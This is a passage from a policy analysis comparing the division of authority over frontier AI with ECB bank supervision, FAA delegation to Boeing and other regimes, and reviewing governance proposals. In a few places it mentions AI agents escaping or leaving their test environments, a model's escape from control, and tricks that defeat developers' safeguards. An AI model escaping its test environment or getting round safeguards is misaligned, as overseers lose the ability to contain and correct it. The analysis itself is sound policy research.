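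The ECB has seldom used this power and probably doesn't need to, because a national supervisor that knows the ECB can take over supervision of a bank has a reason to supervise it properly. The threat is believable because taking over supervision of one bank is a much smaller response than doing so for a country's whole banking system. Bednar's objection that retaliation deters small breaches poorly therefore largely doesn't apply to the ECB's step-in power, but national authorities have no similar power over the ECB.

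### A German bank tests the boundary

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg (L-Bank), a development bank owned by the German state of Baden-Württemberg, tried to move in the other direction, from European to German supervision. Its assets were far above €30 billion, but its business was low-risk and it had the state's guarantee. The law allows exceptions in "particular circumstances", and L-Bank argued that it qualified because German supervision was good enough.

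The EU's General Court rejected this in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in May 2019. In their view, a large bank could avoid ECB supervision only if national supervision would achieve the law's aims better, not just as well. The General Court also reasoned that the ECB had exclusive authority over the supervisory tasks in the law, and that national authorities were helping it carry out those tasks when they supervised the smaller banks.

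Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a different view in a separate case in July 2019. It accepted the new system, but on the understanding that the ECB had not received complete authority over all banks and that national authorities supervised the smaller ones in their own right. Each court's reading favoured its own level of government. The disagreement has had little practical effect so far, because both readings lead to the same division of daily work. It would matter if the ECB tried to take over supervision of many small banks at once.

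In the spring of 2019, EU legislators exempted L-Bank and several other German development banks from EU banking law, which ended the ECB's supervision of them within weeks of the final judgment. Germany helped to write that law as a member of the Council. The courts upheld the division of authority that legislators had set, but a government that disliked the result could still get the law changed. California lacks this option when the EPA reclassifies its waivers.

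### Does the EU fail forward?

The political scientists Erik Jones, R. Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier described this pattern of reform in a 2016 article, *Failing Forward?*. The article combines two older theories that people usually treat as rivals. First, governments with different interests bargain and settle on the least they can all accept, which leaves the new institution incomplete. The missing parts then cause problems that end in a crisis. The crisis makes it very hard to go back, so governments add the smallest further piece they can agree on, and the cycle starts over.

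Banking fits the theory well. In the 1990s governments created a common currency without a common bank supervisor. After the crisis they added a supervisor and a system for winding up failed banks, but not common deposit insurance. The Commission proposed the insurance in 2015, and governments had still not agreed ten years later. If a large bank failed in a country that could not pay its depositors, the theory would predict another emergency summit and another partial repair.

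One objection to failing forward is that it is hard to refute because it sets no time limit. If governments do not integrate further, a defender can say that the next crisis has not come yet. The theory also has trouble explaining why some crises push countries apart. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks had argued in 2009 that European integration was becoming a subject of mass politics, so governments could no longer make such bargains quietly among themselves. Britain's departure from the EU supports their argument. Jones and colleagues partly anticipated this, warning that repeated crises and half-measures could wear down public support for the EU. Failing forward is therefore best read as an account of what happens when leaving would be damaging and voters are not paying close attention, which was roughly the case for bank supervision in 2012.

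### What the AI Office lacks

The theory fits the AI Act less well, because European governments gave the AI Office its authority over models before any disaster had forced them to. A later crisis could still reveal something the Act lacks.

The ECB also started with advantages the AI Office lacks. National authorities had supervised banks for decades, and thousands of their staff could work in joint teams with the ECB's own. No European country had a comparable group of people who knew how to examine a frontier model. The ECB charges banks for the cost of supervising them, so it doesn't have to compete for money from the EU budget. Its supervisors can also start from a bank's capital, an imperfect measure of safety that everybody calculates in roughly the same way.

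The ECB's greatest advantage is the licence. A bank may not take deposits without one and loses its business if the ECB withdraws it, whereas frontier models need no such licence.

### Boeing's engineers as federal certifiers

Aircraft, like banks, need permission before they go into service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each design, and each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before its first delivery, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) explains. The FAA holds all three powers: it makes the rules, inspects aircraft and factories, and can ground a fleet.

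The FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the checking itself. For decades it appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to approve technical work on its behalf. In 2005 it introduced a broader system, Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole unit within a company. Boeing received this authority in 2009. Members of its unit act with the FAA's authority and work separately from the rest of the company, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, but Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing also chose the engineers under the new system, which the FAA had done under the older one.

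The arrangement lasted because it served both sides: Boeing got quicker decisions, and the FAA got help, at no cost to the taxpayer, from people who knew the aircraft far better than its own staff did. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised Boeing's unit of about 1,500. In early October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law intended to make the FAA delegate even more.

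### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would force it down, and would do so again after the pilots corrected it. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025).

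Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training. During development, Boeing's engineers increased the amount MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about this change.

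Delegation contributed in at least two ways. The FAA had handed much of the detailed safety work to Boeing's unit, so fewer FAA engineers could notice what had changed. Members of the unit were also not fully free to object. In a 2016 internal survey that House investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

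After the crashes, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the system was basically sound, and that the FAA would not necessarily have produced a safer aircraft by doing all the work itself. This defense has some merit, because the FAA's most serious mistake was a decision it made itself. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Still, officials who had examined MCAS themselves would have been better placed to judge how urgent the problem was.

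Until the second MAX crash, foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. China then grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so the next day, while the United States waited until 13 March. European officials also insisted on their own review before they let the MAX fly again. This is encouraging for the theory of overlapping authorities, but the overlap only began to work properly after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

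### Reform, withdrawal and return

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves each new member of a company's certification unit. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical new feature, it must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems like MCAS. Managers who put pressure on unit members risk fines, and employees who report problems have more protection. Under the act, the FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that retaliation against unit members at Boeing had become harder but was still possible.

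The FAA had also taken back a power of its own accord. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of poor production quality. These certificates cover individual aircraft, whereas the fatal fault in the MAX was in its design. The FAA took back the power its own inspectors could exercise most easily, at the end of a production line, rather than the one that had failed.

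This turned out to be a weak safeguard. In January 2024, after the FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an almost new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. An inspector looking at the finished aircraft could not have seen that the bolts behind the cabin wall were missing. The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The limit cost Boeing money every month it lasted, so it probably gave the company a stronger reason to improve.

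In September 2025 the FAA began to return the power to Boeing in stages. FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit issued certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality in both sets of weeks (FAA, 2026). From 20 July Boeing could again issue all the certificates for the MAX and the 787.

The alternating weeks were a clever test, and few regulators try anything like it. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they had good reason to be careful. The result is better evidence of how the unit behaves during a trial than of how it will behave in five years, when orders are late and nobody is comparing. The FAA made a more convincing argument when it began the trial, which was that handing back the final certificates would let more inspectors watch critical stages of assembly, where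 someone might have seen that the bolts were missing.

### Certifiers with borrowed power

Boeing's unit can approve an aircraft because the FAA has delegated that authority to it, and the FAA can withdraw the authority without Boeing's consent. Assessors embedded at AI developers have no such delegated authority. If a developer deceived its assessors, no regulator could respond by taking over the certification of its models, because nobody certifies them now.

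AI models are also released much faster than aircraft are certified. The MAX took more than five years to go from launch to certification, and the FAA had time to spend eight months comparing inspections. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after first suspecting that it had critical hacking abilities. A regulator that delegated the checking of such models would have little time to notice the delegates' mistakes, and would face the next model before it had finished learning from the last one.

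Air crashes are easy to recognise, and investigators usually recover enough evidence to explain them. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, authorities around the world grounded the fleet within days. A dangerous model might cause harm that people blame on something else, and if its developer had published the weights, no authority could take it out of use.

However, the FAA could never realistically have responded to the MAX by closing Boeing down, because Boeing is the only large manufacturer of airliners in the United States. The FAA needed penalties that would hurt the company but that it could survive, such as the production limit. If a government comes to depend on two or three AI developers for its defence and much of its economy, it will need similar penalties, because a threat to shut one of them down permanently would not be believable.

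## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases are hard to label as centralised or decentralised because the powers to write rules, inspect and halt operations seldom moved together. Since 2009, for example, the US aviation regulator has delegated inspection work to Boeing, taken part of it back and then returned that part to Boeing, while keeping the power to write rules and ground aircraft. In the table, "up" means towards a higher or more central authority, and "down" means away from it.

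| Case | Rule-setting | Inspection | Stopping power | Trigger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Up from developers to states | Slightly up, through reports and future audits | Stayed with developers | No federal law | Copying kept the laws alike, but nothing requires it |
| Washington and the states | Stayed with states, though Colorado retreated | No change | No change | Spread of state AI laws | Senate held, party ties failed in Utah, courts untested |
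| EU AI Office | Up in 2024 | Up in 2024 and again in 2026 | Up, but only after launch | Planned, with no disaster | Governments' votes in the Council held |
| US government and developers | No binding federal rules | Up, by consent | Up in June 2026, then mostly back | New hacking abilities | Disclaimer of licensing failed, courts split |
| Developers' frameworks | Stayed with developers | Out to invited assessors | Stayed with developers | Competition, and agents escaping tests | Promise to pause failed |
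| China's filing system | Stayed at the centre | Partly down to provinces | Partly down, on loan | Growing number of services | None in law, but the workload protects the provinces |
| Car emissions | Up in 1967 except for California, and up again in 2025 | Moved with the rules | Moved with the rules | Fear of many standards, later party politics | Waiver held for decades, then failed against Congress |
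| Euro-area banks | Already mostly EU law | Up for large banks | Up for all banks | Financial crisis | Step-in power and courts held |
| Boeing and the regulator | Stayed with the regulator | Down, up, and down again | Stayed with the regulator | Staff shortages, then two crashes | Oversight of Boeing's unit failed |

Authority over inspection shifted in every case except Washington's dispute with the states, while authority to set rules clearly shifted in only three. This is probably because companies and governments can agree to share inspection, but new rules usually need a legislature. Agreements are also easier to undo than laws. Boeing lost and regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates within seven years, but nobody has reversed the transfer of bank supervision, which governments wrote into EU law.

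### Do crises centralise authority?

The bank case fits this claim best, since governments that had insisted on having their own supervisors for decades agreed to a common one once they needed rescue money. The other cases fit less well. The AI Office got its powers before any disaster, Boeing regained its certificates, and Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days.

Longer histories also give the claim only modest support. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, compared six federations from their founding to 2010. At ten-year intervals, they scored who made the laws and who carried them out in 22 policy fields, from 1 (only the central government) to 7 (only the states, provinces or cantons). Every federation except Canada became more centralised. Some bursts of centralisation coincided with wars and economic crises,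 but many changes happened without either, and governments sometimes gave back wartime powers. More than three-quarters of the changes in law-making scores were of a single point. The study may undercount temporary centralisation, because scores taken every ten years would miss a power that the centre took and returned between them. It is less likely to have missed lasting centralisation, most of which was gradual.

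Statistical studies disagree about whether crises centralise power, partly because they measure different things. *The Effect of Crises on Fiscal and Political Re-Centralization* (Canavire-Bacarreza, Evia Salas and Martinez-Vazquez, 2025) used data from 75 countries and found that several types of crisis led to fiscal recentralisation. *Extreme Events and the Resilience of Decentralized Governance* followed 91 countries from 1960 to 2018 and found that recessions had no lasting effect on an index of regional governments' authority. Natural disasters reduced that authority, but only outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Armed conflicts increased it, perhaps because governments offer regions autonomy to end a war. The index mostly measures what regions may decide, not how much they spend. In a separate sample of OECD countries, recessions did affect the division of spending. Crises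 may therefore centralise spending more readily than legal authority.

An AI disaster might not resemble any of these events. Floods and earthquakes mostly strike one area, while a dangerous model could cause harm in every state on the same day. The bank case suggests that the powers members give up depend on what they lack. Spain needed money in 2012 and had to accept European supervision of its banks to get it. American states lack people who can examine a frontier model, so after a serious accident they would probably give up inspection before they gave up their own laws.

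### Does delay at the centre cause fragmentation?

Congress's delay has left room for many state laws. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, according to Broadband Breakfast. At the December panel that Keith covered, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Matt Schruers of CCIA warned there that states might define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which laws apply to them.

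The three frontier laws converged during the same delay, so having many laws need not mean fragmentation. Few companies train frontier models, and each later state had a law to copy. Many more lawmakers write laws on chatbots and hiring software, and those laws affect many more firms, so delay seems more likely to cause fragmentation there than in frontier AI.

Many state politicians may also be legislating because Congress has not, rather than to protect their own authority. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Under this bipartisan proposal, the federal government would oversee national and international risks, while states would govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross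 state lines to the federal government. Taken literally, this division would give the federal government the main subject of SB 53 and the laws that copied it. But each year that Congress delays, more people have a reason to keep the state laws. New York is setting up an office to run its law, and Illinois will soon have auditors whose business depends on the Illinois law.

The delay will probably continue. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Democrats won full control of six more state governments. The claim that delay fragments authority will look weaker if those states copy the existing frontier laws in 2027, and stronger if they write conflicting laws and Congress does not resolve the conflict.

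### Do the three powers move separately?

In the United States, inspection of frontier models has shifted towards the federal government, but the other two powers have not. Powers also centralised unevenly in some older federations, though in a different order. Dardanelli and colleagues found that in the United States and Switzerland the centre took over law-making more than administration, so states and cantons increasingly carry out federal policies. With frontier AI, the states acted first on rules and the federal government on inspection. The FRONTIER Act would bring AI closer to the older pattern by setting federal rules that state attorneys general could help enforce.

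Other cases count against the claim. Australia heavily centralised law-making, administration and finance. The ECB received inspection and licensing powers together, and the AI Office received its powers over models in a single law. Powers seem to separate when authority shifts piece by piece and to stay together when legislators design a new body.

Dividing the three powers can leave officials working against one another, as they reportedly did over Fable 5 in June. Congress could fix this without giving all three to one body by specifying what other offices may and may not do after a model passes its tests.

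### Comparing the stabilising mechanisms

A stable division of authority has to restrain both the centre and everyone below it, but most of the mechanisms in these cases restrain only one or the other.

| Mechanism | What it deters | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | Shirking and burden-shifting by states | Companies may still face several stricter laws | Federal officials or judges decide too narrowly what counts as stricter |
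| Equivalence clause | Encroachment, by giving the centre less reason to preempt | The state may lose first-hand reports | The two standards drift apart, as car standards did |
| Sunset date | Encroachment, by making the centre ask again | Uncertainty and repeated political fights | Renewal becomes routine, or a useful rule lapses |
| Step-in power | Shirking by a lower authority | The centre needs staff who could take over | The centre overuses it, or nobody believes the threat |
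| Shared incident reports | Shirking by developers, and concealment | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | The developer has not noticed the incident |
| Independent assessors | Shirking by developers | Fees and access to sensitive information | The developer chooses, pays or delays them |
| Courts | Encroachment | Months or years of litigation | The ruling comes too late, or legislators change the law |

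More audits and incident reports would not have stopped Commerce from issuing the June order. The FRONTIER Act's procedure for suspending a model may therefore do more for stability than its audit rules, because the procedure would restrain the national government.

The effect of a sunset date depends on who loses when the date passes. The June draft limited preemption to three years but would have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A short limit makes sense for preemption, because the states recover their authority if Congress does nothing. It would make less sense for information sharing, because a lapse would mainly help attackers. The draft erred by also ending its federal audit duties after three years, since states regaining their authority is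 no reason to end a federal safety rule.

A step-in power is credible only if the central body could do the work itself. The ECB can threaten to take over the supervision of a small bank because it already supervises large ones. The AI Office has too few staff to credibly threaten to take over the work of 27 countries' AI authorities.

Sharing incident reports costs little compared with bank-style supervision, yet few countries have arrangements for it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review relied on public information and may have missed confidential channels. Near misses are especially useful because officials can learn from them before anyone gets hurt, but companies have the least reason to disclose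 them.

Courts strongly influenced the balance of power in Australia, Canada and the United States, according to Dardanelli and colleagues, who add that judges rarely stray far from mainstream opinion. Formal protections mattered less than might be expected. Australia and Switzerland both require a popular vote to change the constitution, yet they were among the federations that centralised most. Canada's provinces gained a little authority, even though they do not hold the powers that the constitution leaves unassigned. They are few and mostly large, and many citizens identify strongly with them. This favours Bednar's popular safeguard over her structural ones, which is a bad sign for state AI laws because few Californians are as attached to SB 53 as many Quebecers are to Quebec.

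### Licensed private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving outside assessors official standing without making assessment compulsory. A legislature would create a commission to license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards.

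Certifiers might compete for clients by being lenient. To deter this, Ball would let the commission cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients. Suppose a lenient certifier would save the San Francisco company $4 million a year, and the protection is worth $100 million a year. The company should prefer a strict certifier if the lenient one is over 4 percentage points more likely to lose its licence that year. Each client also has a reason to worry about the others, because one company's accident could lead to all of them losing their protection.

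The aviation regulator's trouble with Boeing could recur in AI certification. If the three largest developers shared a certifier, the commission might hesitate to cancel its licence, because doing so would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Limiting how many large developers one certifier may serve would make the threat of cancellation more believable.

The certifiers would work across state lines, so one certificate could satisfy several states, which the current equivalence clauses do not allow. But the legal protection would exist only in states that adopted the scheme, which is partly why Ball prefers a federal version.

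Companies would remain liable for harm from their own use of models, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the agents that left its test environment. The limit is sensible because a company has more control over its own tests than over its customers. It also means the reward for joining has little to do with internal models, which are the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

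### Safety buffers borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) focuses mainly on internal models. Its two-layer proposal borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. One layer is an early-warning system in which developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a standing group of specialists with a plan ready for that kind of threat. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as one trick that defeats two developers' safeguards.

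The other layer would require larger safety buffers for riskier models, such as more testing, tighter network isolation or slower deployment, much as banks hold more capital against riskier loans. Mehta's main measure of risk multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both scored from 0 to 1. If the San Francisco company's 1.2 × 10^26 operations are treated as effective compute, its model would score 6 × 10^24 with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1. If the company connected the model to more systems and its reach rose to 0.4, the score would quadruple without any change to the model itself.

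A further measure is the total number of hours experts have spent trying to break the model, with more weight for independent testers and deeper access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour with the public interface. Another measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

The autonomy scale compares each model with the most autonomous system so far. If a rival launched a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the San Francisco company's score would halve, even though its own model would be as dangerous as before. Mehta treats this moving scale as an advantage and adds an index that would tighten requirements when the whole industry speeds up. But the index relies partly on the same scores, so a race could hold down the readings meant to reveal it.

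Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail, including capture by industry, abuse by the state and gaming of the measures. Banks have long chosen favourable assumptions to lower their capital requirements. To limit this, the latest Basel rules do not let a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets count for less than 72.5% of the standard estimate. Mehta wants standard scoring tables to play a similar role for AI.

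Abuse by the state looks like the most immediate of these dangers in the United States. Mehta suggests that the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls could receive the reports, which would be voluntary at first. Developers would then describe their models' most dangerous abilities to the department that cut off Anthropic in June. Mehta also proposes legal limits on how officials use the information and court review of major decisions. A company might reasonably wait for those limits before reporting anything.

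Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. An AI developer has no balance sheet of capabilities to audit, and no central bank can resolve a model's escape by lending money.

### Plans filed in advance and powers that expire

Mengesha's registry of emergency plans would need less measurement. Cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans, as well as developers. The public authority in charge would check the plans for gaps and conflicts in advance, and could reward good ones with public computing power or eligibility for government contracts.

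A plan from Commerce could have made the June episode less confusing by setting out for Anthropic what kind of finding leads to a cut-off, who decides, and what evidence ends it. However, Mengesha observes that vagueness preserves bargaining power, and the White House has kept even its testing procedure secret. The proposed rewards would not lead the White House to be more open, because it does not need government contracts.

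*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes polycentric governance in which people, the state, businesses and some AI systems are all centres of power that check one another. Authority would move to the central level while rapid progress created systemic risks, then back to lower levels once central rules became too rigid. Emergency uses of AI by the state would end automatically, and independent boards could revoke them sooner.

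Getting authority back is the difficult part. The aviation regulator took more than six years to return all of Boeing's MAX certificates, and it had inspection data to help it decide. Under the polycentric proposal, somebody would have to judge that AI progress had become safe enough for the centre to give up its authority, and the centre has an interest in the answer. An expiry date helps because the centre must then win a vote to keep its power, whereas otherwise the states would have to win one to recover theirs.

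*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes moving steadily towards central control. Governments would first review the risks of large training runs and could later require approval for both training and release. An international agency would monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. This would settle who can stop a model and give developers a strong reason to comply, since they cannot train frontier models without chips. The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need huge and visible data centres, as Belfield acknowledges. It would also create the kind of central authority identified as a danger in the worked game, with penalties so severe that its members would struggle to restrain it.

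### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

All these designs have to settle which companies the rules cover. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use an economic model of two companies to show how much this can matter. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, like the Lyon start-up, adapts it for customers. Both can invest in safety, customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

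The developer brings safety up to a level *a* at a cost of *a*². The specialist then raises it to *b* at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². If the product earns *b* and the companies split this equally, the developer's profit is *b*/2 − *a*² and the specialist's is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². With no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the safety level, which reaches 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4. The developer does better by spending nothing, because it knows the specialist must reach the minimum anyway. The specialist does only the minimum, so the product is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

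| Required safety level | Developer's level (*a*) | Final level (*b*) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these figures, any requirement on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A lower requirement changes nothing, and one of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind reduces safety. They also found the effect in simulations where companies invested in performance as well as safety.

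Requirements on both companies double the final level of safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies could not have achieved this with an informal promise, because the specialist would have cut back once the developer had paid for its part. This is another reason a developer might sincerely ask for regulation.

The model assumes that both companies obey the rules, that safety is a single quantity, and that the specialist can add what the developer left out. A start-up can filter a chatbot's answers, but it cannot easily remove an AI model's ability to find software flaws. Customers may also pay little to prevent harm to strangers. The result therefore applies better to hiring tools than to catastrophic risks. It does not cover AI models that a developer uses only internally.

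In the model, a federal minimum below what the developer would have done anyway has no effect. The danger would come instead if Congress barred states from regulating developers, let them keep their rules for companies that use AI, and required almost nothing of developers itself. The governors' proposed division of work could lead to this outcome if Congress took over developer regulation and then neglected it.

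### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and they are not independent. Six are mainly American, and four of those involve many of the same companies and officials in 2025 and 2026. A different result in the 2024 presidential election might have changed several cases at once.

The AI cases also have short records, so a safeguard may appear to have held only because nobody has pushed hard against it.

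The older regimes have the opposite problem, because they are all ones that lasted long enough to provide a record. Arrangements that collapsed after five years would be just as informative, and including some might make the safeguards look weaker. Long-lived regimes also keep changing. Mehta notes that US officials tightened the process for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed reversing part of that change in 2026.

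Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn of an "analogy trap", in which policymakers treat AI as a familiar kind of product or infrastructure and miss what is different about it. Comparing AI to cars, banks and aircraft makes central control look more practical than it may be, because an authority can recall a car, close a bank or ground a plane, but cannot recall published weights. A comparison with software piracy or encryption would have drawn more attention to that problem and less to which government should be in charge.
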